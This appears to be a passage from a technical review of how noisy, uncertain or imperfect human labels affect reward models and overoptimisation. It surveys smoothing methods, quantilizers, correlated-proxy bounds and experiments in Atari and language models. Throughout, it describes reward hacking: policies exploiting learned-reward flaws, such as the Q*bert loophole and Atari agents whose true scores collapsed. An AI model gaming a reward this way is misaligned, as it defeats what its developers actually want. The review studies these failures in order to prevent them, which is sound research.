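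Smaller rewards don't solve the problem either. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study three options with true rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy whose scores also stay between 0 and 1. A good option has plenty of data and a bad one has a single comparison. With a probability of at least 10%, that comparison gives the wrong result and the trained policy loses more than 0.15 of true reward. They prove this for DPO, IPO and two similar methods. In a second case, the starting policy is already the best available, but the option it chooses most often loses a rare comparison by chance, and training makes the policy worse.

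### Softening labels by formula

The simplest remedy is label smoothing, which replaces every label of 1 with 1 − ε. If Δ is the learned reward of the winner minus that of the loser, the loss for each pair is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ)

and it is smallest at Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1 the best gap is log 9 for every pair, whether the annotator hesitated or not. In the three-option example, a wrong label would put option 3 ahead by 2.2 instead of infinity. Strong optimisation would still choose it.

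The measured effects of smoothing are small and inconsistent. When Kim and colleagues added it to DPO, the MT-bench score fell from 7.40 to 7.12, whether ε was 0.1 or 0.2. Rashidinejad and Tian compared DPO with and without smoothing on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, adjusted for length. Smoothing helped slightly in three of their four settings and hurt in the fourth. Both teams trained policies, but benchmark scores after training don't show where overoptimisation begins.

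Zhu and colleagues soften labels according to how much data supports them. Their method, iterative data smoothing, starts with ordinary labels and the loss

−y · log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) · log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is now the reward of the first option minus that of the second, and y starts at 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost. After each pass through the data, the method moves every label towards the model's own prediction:

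new y = (1 − κ) · y + κ · σ(Δ)

The step size κ is the same for every pair, but Δ moves faster for pairs with more comparisons. If people compared a pair hundreds of times, the reward fits the observed frequencies before the labels change much. If they compared it only once, the label drifts towards a half before the reward changes much.

When the same option always wins in a single pair, the update equations limit the gap between the two options' rewards. If the label moves ten times as fast as the reward, the gap settles at about 0.05. If the reward moves a hundred times as fast as the label, it settles at about 3.4. In the three-option example, option 3 stays near its starting score, while the thousand comparisons with option 2 raise option 1's score above option 3's.

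This also explains why ordinary reward models often do best after one pass. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, the gap between two options' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). Option 1 would typically have about 460 net wins, and option 3 can have at most one.

They tested the method with policy optimisation, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward to label comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. They trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a small language model against them by reinforcement learning. The gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary training but kept rising with smoothing. This is the most direct evidence that softer labels delay overoptimisation. However, the ordinary and smoothed reward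 models learned from the same simulated choices, so the benefit came from the training method, not from preserving information in human labels. If smoothing also shrank the gaps between rewards, some of the benefit may reflect weaker optimisation.

Rashidinejad and Tian's dynamic labels work similarly. They move each label towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the model:

target label = (σ(Δ) − q) / (p − q)

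where p and q are the shares of comparisons that the first and second options won. For a pair with one comparison, won by the first option, p is 1 and q is 0, so the target is σ(Δ), just as in iterative data smoothing. The difference lies in the starting point. Zhu's rewards begin level, so rare pairs drift towards indifference. Dynamic labels keep rare pairs close to the preferences of the initial policy, which is better if that policy was good and worse if it wasn't.

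Rashidinejad and Tian added dynamic labels to their own training objective, which already discouraged the policy from relying on poorly covered answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose by about 2 to 3.6 percentage points in each of the four settings. They didn't track a gold reward in these comparisons, so the gain could have come from less gaming or from better learning.

### A Bayesian limit

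A newer method expresses the doubt as a prior belief. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model to give each response two numbers, one for its quality and one for how much evidence supports that judgement. For a pair of responses, the numbers define a Beta distribution, which is a spread of possible values for z, the chance that people prefer the winner. Its mean is μ = σ(Δ), and a number c sets how narrow it is. The loss is

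−E[log z] + λ · KL(Beta(μc, (1 − μ)c) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

Beta(1, 1) treats every value of z as equally likely, so the second term penalises confidence. For a pair on its own, the best mean is

μ = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

With λ = 1, this probability is 2/3, exactly what fitting two wins out of three would give. With λ = 0.1, it is 11/12, which corresponds to a gap of 2.4. The model also reads N example comparisons that show which standard to apply, and one version divides λ by N. In that version, with λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the best gap grows to 4.4.

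The paper overstates this result as a guarantee against overoptimisation. The limit applies to labelled pairs and is the same for all of them, so on a single pair the method acts like label smoothing. A flipped label produces the same confidence in the wrong response. The proof also doesn't cover answer C.

They did optimise policies on mathematics problems. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 37.2% to 53.8% with their Bayesian reward at λ = 0.1, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% for a program that checked the final answers. Accounting for uncertainty probably doesn't explain the gain, since accuracy was 50.2% under the tighter limit of λ = 0.5. The Bradley-Terry reward also came from a different underlying model, and only the Bayesian reward was given eight examples of correct and incorrect reasoning.

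### Asking how much better

Graded labels record which pairs are close, which a formula can't supply. Annotators might call one response "slightly better" or "significantly better", and their response times could in principle provide similar grades. Whether the grades limit the reward depends on the loss.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe several losses in use. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m that was larger for stronger preferences:

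−log σ(Δ − m)

Another approach multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference. Neither this weighting nor the margin gives a finite best gap for a pair with one label, since raising Δ always lowers the loss. With the margin, a stronger preference only means that a larger gap is needed to reach the same loss. A third approach assigns probabilities to the grades, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and uses them as soft labels. The best gaps are then 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, but the engineer has picked the probabilities by hand.

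Kim and colleagues derive the soft label from a numerical margin m between the two responses:

p = σ(βm), with loss −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

Here β is the rationality coefficient, and the best gap is βm, so a pair with a small margin gets a small gap. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each response, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached 7.53 on MT-bench, against 7.40 for DPO. The advantage was larger on SHP, where the margins came from Reddit users' votes. The policy reached 7.23 there, while DPO reached 6.49, below the untrained model's 6.84. Deleting pairs with small margins, a common way to clean data, helped on SHP but reduced the UltraFeedback score to about 7.

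They also tested overoptimisation with best-of-N, drawing up to 256 responses to each MT-bench question. With ordinary reward models, quality peaked at 64 responses, and with the smaller model it had dropped slightly at 256 responses. With soft labels, quality kept improving. Smaller gaps between rewards can't explain this result, because best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so the soft labels must have changed the ranking. However, GPT-4 both supplied the margins and graded the outcome, so the reward model may have learned GPT-4's preferences in finer detail. The experiment also didn't include any human uncertainty.

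Afsharrad and colleagues let the data decide how far apart the grades are. Their model places a series of thresholds along the line of possible gaps, and the probability of a grade depends on where Δ falls:

P(grade k) = σ(upper threshold − Δ) − σ(lower threshold − Δ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded grade. With grades alone, rewards can still grow without limit if the model can place every pair's reward gap between the correct thresholds, because multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 then always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large thresholds. Judging from the formula, this doesn't limit the gap for pairs with the top grade, which has no upper threshold, so a model that memorised such a pair could keep raising its gap.

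On RewardBench, a test of reward models, their method made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The average size of an error, measured as the gap in favour of the wrong response, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. They argue that this matters for later training because confident errors mislead a policy most. But the threshold penalty may shrink the whole reward scale, which would make errors smaller without correcting any rankings. The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale. The study didn't optimise a policy against the reward model.

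### When people disagree

Disagreement between annotators provides soft labels without asking anyone for a grade. It can also reveal that people are judging by different standards, which a single number doesn't show. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these unrecorded differences "hidden context" and proves that ordinary preference learning combines such judgements like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

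Suppose response A is worth 1 to everyone, while B is worth 4 to 60% of people and −4 to the rest. A is better on average, since B's average value is 0.8. But at β = 1, B wins 57% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives B the higher reward.

Their alternative learns a spread of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

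where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, so nobody has to label the disagreement. The spread shows up in how a response fares against different opponents. Against responses that everyone values at −2, 0 and 2, the divisive B wins 65%, 60% and 53% of the time. A response that everyone values at 0.4 would win 92%, 60% and 17%. Once a system has the spread, it can score responses cautiously, for example by a value near the bottom of the distribution, which would put A well ahead of B.

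The jailbreak experiment applied this to HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. An answer that complies looks good when judged for helpfulness and terrible when judged for harmlessness, so its scores should be widely spread. The researchers gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher. This happened less often with cautious scoring than with an ordinary reward model. The test is closer to gaming than a normal accuracy test, because jailbreaks exploit the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which a single average score hides. But the researchers only scored existing answers and didn't train a policy to search for new ones.

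The best-known comparison of human uncertainty with clean labels is an image recognition study, *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected about 50 judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. They trained some classifiers on the proportion of people who chose each category and others on the single official label. Those trained on the proportions did better on images unlike those in training and were more robust to adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm alters the pixels to cause a mistake.

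An adversarial attack resembles reward hacking because both search for inputs that a learned function misjudges. But the attacker may only alter an existing photograph slightly, while a policy can produce new answers. Soft labels for images also carry more information than soft labels for preferences. If 70% of people see a cat and 30% a dog, the label shows that "dog" is a reasonable mistake, whereas uniform smoothing gives the same weight to dogs and lorries. A comparison between two responses has only one possible wrong answer, so its soft label conveys only how much doubt there is.

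### Whether artificial doubt does as well

Artificial smoothing can limit the size of a reward as effectively as human uncertainty can, but it carries no information about which comparisons are uncertain. That information seems to matter for accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, labels that varied with the margin scored 7.53, against 7.12 for uniform smoothing, though the margins came from an AI. Kaufmann and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results suggest the same is true with real annotators, since ranking comparisons by agreement helped and ranking them at random hurt. They didn't optimise a policy against either reward.

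For overoptimisation, the evidence leans the other way, because iterative data smoothing produced the clearest improvement without using human uncertainty. It does use the number of comparisons behind each label, which uniform smoothing ignores. A fair test would give both approaches the same number of human judgements. Having five annotators judge one pair gives a better measure of how uncertain its label is, while having one annotator judge each of five pairs covers more answers. Wider coverage may help more against an error like the one in answer C's score.

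Human disagreement also can't limit the reward for a mistake that all the annotators share. If five annotators all prefer a confident wrong answer, their soft label is 1 and the reward for confidence has no limit, whereas uniform smoothing would at least cap it.

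## Imperfect demonstrations as examples of bad behaviour and as a limit on optimisation

Flawless demonstrations leave the reward for a lot of behaviour unconstrained, like answer C's score in the three-answer example. A careful driver, for instance, never shows what is wrong with driving on the verge. Imperfect demonstrations could help even if nobody can model the demonstrators' biases, because a reward model can learn to score failures low if someone labels them. Training can also limit how far the optimiser moves from human behaviour, but this allows it to copy any mistakes in that behaviour.

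### Learning from ranked attempts

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts from a set of attempts ranked from worst to best. A neural network scores every moment of an attempt, and training fits the Bradley-Terry model to the attempts' total scores.

Most earlier methods looked for a reward that made the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so they inherited the demonstrator's faults. A reward of zero everywhere meets this criterion, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Even a single ranked pair of attempts rules out that reward, because it scores both attempts equally.

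The researchers used partly trained programs as demonstrators for eight Atari games and ranked 12 attempts per game by true score. They cut the attempts into short pieces to get thousands of comparisons, then trained a policy on the learned reward. The table shows the best of three training runs for six of the games.

| Game | Best demonstration | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
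| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but the learned rewards had flaws. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won, presumably because the better demonstrations had also lasted longer. Researchers call this causal confusion, where the reward model rewards something that merely accompanies success. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, and the policy found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The trick happened to earn points, but nothing in the ranked failures would have stopped the policy from finding one that didn't.

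Bad attempts were useful training data for T-REX. It also tolerated some errors in how the attempts were ranked, but those errors did not help it. In a simulated hopping task, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Online workers also ranked the Atari attempts, giving six judgements per pair, and the most common answer became the label. These labels were right only 63% to 88% of the time, and the policy beat the demonstrator in five games instead of seven.

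### Making bad examples by adding noise

Ranking takes effort, so Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, replaced the human ranking with one based on artificial noise. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate unranked demonstrations, then runs it with a set probability of swapping each action for a random one. It assumes that runs with more noise are worse, and T-REX learns a reward from the resulting ranking. For Atari, they used five noise levels between 2% and 100%, with 20 runs at each.

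Whatever becomes more common as noise increases is probably bad, whatever becomes rarer is probably good, and whatever is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. Policies trained on rewards learned this way beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the score fell from 14 to −9.5. On Q*bert, the policy scored 22,544 by exploiting a known loophole in the game. The experiment treated game points as the true reward, so the exploit counted as a success.

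A weakness of this approach is that random actions make many things worse at once. Suppose a robot is carrying cups across a room, and noise makes it jerkier and less likely to arrive. The ranking doesn't show whether people care about arriving or about smooth movement. If the reward model rewards only smoothness, the robot can maximise its reward by standing still. Brown and colleagues checked for one shortcut of this kind by training policies with a fixed bonus for every moment they stayed alive. Policies trained with D-REX did better than these in every game except Pong.

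They also prove that a full ranking of policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing the best policy does, and often leaves less. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, each random comparison halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven comparisons would leave less than 1% of them. Comparisons between noisy versions of a single policy are not random, though, and many of them may rule out the same rewards.

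D-REX adds noise after people have finished demonstrating, and it works only if the imitation policy is clearly better than random. It is sometimes taken as evidence that noise improves reward learning, but what it supports is having bad examples. An engineer could produce those by collecting careful demonstrations and degrading them later, so D-REX gives no reason to collect careless ones.

### Asking about behaviour nobody has shown

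Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generated bad examples deliberately. Their method, ReQueST, learns to predict how an environment responds to actions, then uses these predictions to invent behaviour for a person to label as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
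- behaviour with the highest predicted reward
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far

Researchers can target gaming directly by searching for behaviour with high predicted reward. In the three-answer example, this search would pick out answer C, which has a learned score of 3, and a person would mark it as bad before any policy was trained on it.

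One test used a square map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, so the demonstrations never went near it. A reward model fitted to them would have rewarded moving up and to the right even beyond the goal. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, where the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error. The researchers then optimised an agent's behaviour against the learned reward, starting it in the upper right corner, beside the trap, and it never entered the trap. When they instead collected labels on behaviour from the training environment, the reward model detected none of the unsafe positions, and the agent failed 75% of the time.

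The users in this experiment were programs that always gave the correct label, so the improvement came from covering bad behaviour, not from label noise. It also depended on the agent facing a new situation. When the agent started where it had trained, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes did worse. Real people can also find strange invented behaviour hard to judge.

Human slips are a poor substitute for this kind of search. Suppose a person slips on 1% of steps, and each slip is equally likely to be any of ten wrong actions. The probability of a particular sequence of five wrong actions is then 0.001⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. Slips show what happens one or two errors away from competent behaviour, while an optimiser can find an exploit that takes many coordinated steps.

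### Demonstrators of mixed skill

More recently, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Imitating the Imperfect* whether a learner can sort good behaviour from bad by itself. They assume that every demonstrator mixes good and bad behaviour, in unknown proportions that differ between people. An action that is more common among skilled demonstrators than among unskilled ones is then probably good. Their method, LEOS-IL, alternates between estimating each demonstrator's skill and estimating each action's quality.

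Swapping good and bad would fit the data equally well, which is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image problem. A person resolves this by checking five labels, though checking one worked about as well. The researchers then train a policy using the quality estimates as its reward, and keep updating the estimates as the policy produces new behaviour.

The experiments used simulated robots and six artificial demonstrators, which mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of it. The share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in the other. The baseline was GAIL, a standard imitation method, trained only on the good actions, as if someone had cleaned the data perfectly. The table shows the true reward of the resulting policies.

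| Simulated robot | Good actions only, wide range of skill | All actions, wide range of skill | Good actions only, low skill | All actions, low skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,660 | 6,085 | 5,542 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,278 | 8,751 | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 294 | 305 | 244 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 3,703 | 3,959 | 3,533 | 2,962 |

Keeping the bad actions did about as well as removing them perfectly when the demonstrators ranged widely in skill, but it did worse on three of the four robots when most demonstrators were bad. Pan and colleagues credit the bad actions with part of the small gains in the wide-range test, but the two sets of results also come from different algorithms. GAIL did very badly when trained on all the data as if every action were good, earning only 1,387 with the Ant robot in the wide-range test.

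The practical benefit is that nobody has to clean the data by hand, which matters because no real team has a perfect filter. But even a perfect estimate of quality doesn't rule out gaming. Pan and colleagues note that a policy can get more reward by repeating a few highly rated actions than by doing the whole task well. Their proof that optimisation recovers the best policy assumes that this doesn't happen and that the policy stays within the situations in the demonstrations.

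### Using human behaviour as a boundary

An alternative to correcting the learned reward is to limit how far the optimiser can follow it. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a rule for this called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions people might take by learned reward, keeps the top fraction q, and draws from that fraction in proportion to how often people take each action:

π_q(y) = π_ref(y) / q if y is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

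Here π_ref is the distribution of human behaviour. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people, so for any harm c(y) that is never negative,

expected harm under π_q ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under π_ref

The bound holds however bad the learned reward is. In the worst case, the learned reward puts every harmful slip at the very top, and the largest possible share of slips is then:

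| Fraction kept (q) | If 0.1% of human actions are harmful slips | If cleaning cuts slips to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% |

Cleaning the reference data by a factor of ten makes the guarantee ten times stronger, or lets the system optimise ten times harder with the same guarantee. But cleaning can also remove unusual behaviour that is good. Suppose ordinary actions are worth 1, rare excellent ones 3 and slips −10, and the learned reward wrongly ranks slips above excellent actions. With q = 1%, the results are:

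| Human data | Average true reward of the data | True reward after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% slips, 1% excellent | 1.01 | 1.70 |
| 0.01% slips, 1% excellent | 1.02 | 2.87 |
| 0.01% slips, none excellent | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Removing accidental errors from the demonstrations helps, but removing the excellent actions too makes the system do worse than if it had copied people at random. The optimiser depends on variety in what people do deliberately. Accidents also add variety, but mostly in the form of errors that selection can amplify.

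The guarantee weakens over long tasks. If a system keeps the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is among people. Selecting among whole plans restores the original bound, but requires a way to sample complete plans as people would make them. The bound also holds only if an action does the same harm whoever takes it, which is not the case if people usually notice and fix their mistakes.

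### How other limits treat rare mistakes

Best-of-N gives a similar guarantee. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, 100 draws include at least one harmful output 9.5% of the time, so best-of-100 can't choose a harmful output more often than that. If 0.01% are harmful, the limit is 1%.

A KL penalty doesn't cap any single response in this way. In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps C and A, which together make up exactly half of the original answers. C's share rises from 1% to 2%, and the true reward rises from 0.48 to 0.96. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is log(1/q), or 0.69. A policy that maximises learned reward under a KL penalty, with τ set to reach the same divergence, gives C 23% of the time and earns only 0.39. The KL divergence averages over all behaviour, so one rare response can become far more common if its learned reward is high enough. (If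 error-free labels make reward gaps infinite, the penalty may not work at all.)

The example favours the quantilizer because C is only mildly bad. If C's true reward were −100, doubling its frequency would lower the average from −0.51 to −1.02. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on how much harm the reference behaviour already does.

### When the learned reward is only correlated with the true one

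Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) relate how far a policy can safely move from the reference to the quality of the learned reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, restate their definition of reward hacking and extend their work. In this definition, ρ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the reference policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when ρ is positive but optimising the learned reward produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference does. The three-answer example meets this definition because its rewards have a correlation of 0.73, yet the KL-penalised policy at τ = 0.5 earns less true reward than the reference.

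Laidlaw's team replaced the KL penalty with

λ · √χ², where χ² = average of (π / π_ref)² under the reference − 1

and λ is the standard deviation of the learned reward times √(1 − ρ²). A weaker correlation means a larger penalty. Squaring the ratio also makes it expensive to favour a rare action. Raising C from 1% to 49.5% adds 24.5 to χ² but only 1.9 to the KL divergence.

Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the learned one. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference, and let m be the policy's average learned reward on that scale. They prove that

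gain in true reward ≥ ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

In the original units, this guarantees that the quantilizer with q = 0.5 gains at least 0.23 over the reference, and it actually gains 0.48. For the KL-penalised policy at τ = 0.5, the same guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.53, and the policy loses exactly that much.

If cleaning the reference data reduced C to 0.1% of answers, with A and B equally common, the correlation would rise to 0.97, although C's score would be just as wrong. An analyst who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the reward had improved. But the χ² divergence from moving to C would be about ten times as large, so the cleaner reference would still give better protection.

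The proof doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes, because the correlation gives no information about them. In practice, a neural network has to estimate how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still reached places the reference policy had never visited, because that network had received too little training. Training the network for longer reduced the problem.

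They optimised policies in five settings, including traffic control, a simulated pandemic and a language model. Their policies had better worst-case results than the earlier method's and remained competitive on true reward. However, most of the flawed rewards were designed by hand, and in the language-model test a small reward model stood in for a larger one. The experiments didn't compare clean and noisy human data. The method also needs a value for ρ, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. The researchers acknowledge there is no principled way to choose it.

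### Keeping failures out of the reference

A failed attempt with a correct label can teach the reward model to give similar behaviour a low score, but including the same attempt in the reference data reduces the optimiser's penalty for choosing similar behaviour. Adding uniform noise to the reference is especially risky because it gives every action some probability, so no action is ruled out, even though nobody has checked which ones are safe.

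The two datasets can be different. Engineers could train the reward model on a wide range of labelled behaviour, including failures, and build the reference from varied but carefully checked behaviour. None of these studies tested that combination with real human mistakes.

A strict boundary would also rule out doing better than the demonstrators, which is the main attraction of learning from failures. A quantilizer can only choose among things people already do, so it could not have reached T-REX's score of 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32. But it would probably have avoided T-REX's score of 0 in Hero, where the average demonstration scored 6,742.

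## Optimising against rewards learned from clean and from noisy labels

A few teams have tested directly whether noise protects a learned reward. They reversed some of the labels, optimised a policy against the resulting reward, and compared it with one optimised against a reward learned from clean labels. The random errors made little difference in some tasks and made gaming worse in others.

### Selecting for lucky errors

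In a model from Gao and colleagues, the learned reward is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed. In this example, each has mean 0 and variance 1. Choosing the response with the highest learned reward favours high values of Z as well as high values of X. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

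The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The learned reward has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the highest of 1,000 scores averages 4.58. The true reward X and the error Z vary equally, so each contributes half of that, and best-of-1,000 yields an average true reward of 2.29. Without the error, it would yield 3.24, and about 56 draws would be enough to reach 2.29.

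Errors like this reduce the gain from optimisation but don't reverse it, because each extra unit of score still brings half a unit of true reward on average. The gain also never reverses with any other independent error that has a log-concave density, which roughly means one peak and tails that thin out at least exponentially.

The harm is easy to miss under a KL penalty. In this example, a policy trained with penalty weight τ gains 1/τ in true reward with or without the error. But the error doubles the policy's KL divergence from the reference, from 1/(2τ²) to 1/τ², and the extra divergence comes from optimising the error, which adds no true reward. At equal KL divergence, the noisy policy gains 71% as much true reward as the clean one, the same ratio as for best-of-N.

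More labels can repair this kind of damage, because random errors average out. If four times as many labels cut the variance of Z to a quarter, best-of-1,000 gives 2.90 instead of 2.29.

### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes if errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose 999 in 1,000 responses are scored correctly, and the remaining one has an error so large that its score barely depends on its true reward. Suppose too that these large errors vary widely in size. The table shows the average true reward of the response that best-of-N selects.

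| Responses drawn (N) | No error | Normal error | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With rare, enormous errors, the true reward first rises with more draws and then falls back to the average for an unselected response. By 10,000 draws, at least one response almost certainly has such an error, and the one with the largest error is selected regardless of its quality.

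With 1,000 draws, the reward model with normal errors is much safer to optimise against than the model with rare errors, even though it is less accurate. On random pairs of responses, it picks the better one 75% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the model with rare errors, so choosing between them with an ordinary accuracy test would lead to the wrong choice.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which Khalaf and colleagues cite, shows that a KL penalty does not prevent reward hacking when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the reference policy produces a response scoring above t with probability 1/t², so a score above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces such a response once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains at least 1,000 in learned reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only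 about 0.02. If the score is all error, the policy has gained nothing in true reward. This would be impossible with normal errors, because extreme scores are so rare under the reference that producing them often enough to gain this much requires a large KL divergence.

Errors in human labels can produce either pattern. When the reward model has many comparisons, independent mistakes tend to average out, leaving modest errors. When it has only one or two, a single mistake can give a response a huge score, as in Zhu and colleagues' example of an option that people compared only once. The overall rate of mistakes is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which also depends on where the mistakes fall and how far the reward model spreads their effect to similar responses.

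Errors confined to the top of the ranking can be enough to make optimisation backfire. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. They then built flawed rewards that reversed the order of only the best summaries. Even when this affected just the top 5%, drawing more summaries and keeping the one with the highest flawed reward (best-of-N) eventually lowered the true reward. From about 50 draws, a softer selection rule, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring response, achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. The researchers designed the error by hand, so the test doesn't show that noisy labels cause errors of this kind.

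### Human and simulated labels in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of human and error-free labels in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games, using a reward model fitted to comparisons between 1.7-second clips. A program compared the clips by game score in most runs, and contractors compared them in others. The agents first imitated an expert, then practised for 50 million steps while up to 6,800 labels arrived.

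Agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on the program's labels in one game, Beamrider, about as well in most of the others, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each setting had only one run with human labels, compared with three with the program's labels, so small differences mean little.

The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by making the labelling program err at various rates. Errors at the human rate had a minor effect in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few comparisons are informative. In Breakout and Pong, the larger problem was that the contractors consistently valued hitting the ball above scoring points. Noise probably doesn't explain the success in Beamrider either; the researchers suspect that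 people rewarded useful steps towards scoring.

Weaker optimisation can't easily explain these results. Random label errors usually shrink the differences between learned rewards, but Ibarz and colleagues regularly rescaled the rewards to the same standard deviation, so agents received rewards of about the same size whether the labels were noisy or clean.

The researchers also saw agents game the learned reward. In some runs the learned reward rose while the game score dropped, especially when labels were noisy. These episodes were temporary, because new labels covered whatever the agent was currently doing and corrected the reward. Lasting hacking appeared only when the researchers froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes and its game score collapsed. In most of these games,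 continuing to collect labels was safer than using the frozen reward model, even though 5–10% of the new labels were wrong.

### Reversing a quarter of the labels

Language models allow a closer test because researchers can keep the responses fixed and change only the labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) adapted Gao's set-up to small open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters answered each of 46,000 prompts twice. A gold model with 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on human preferences, labelled the better answer in each pair. Coste and colleagues then made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate how often human annotators disagree.

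They fitted reward models to both versions and optimised against them in two ways. One was best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Best-of-N gives a particularly fair comparison, because its KL divergence depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 12,500 this is 8.4 for both clean and noisy labels. Best-of-N also doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps, so it doesn't matter that noise shrinks them.

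The study tested ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, so most of its evidence about noise is indirect. That evidence suggests that noisy labels make learned rewards easier to game. When the researchers reproduced Gao's best-of-N curves, they used noisy labels because overoptimisation was otherwise hard to observe within their range of N. Combining five reward models improved the final gold reward over the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, which suggests that noise hurt single models more than ensembles.

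The percentages may exaggerate the difference, since the same improvement is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the ensemble's chosen answer had a higher gold score than a single model's. With best-of-N and a penalty for disagreement between the models, the ensemble won 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones, so noise hardly changed its advantage by that measure. One possible explanation is that noise lowered scores mainly through a small number of very bad answers, which lower an average more than they lower a win rate.

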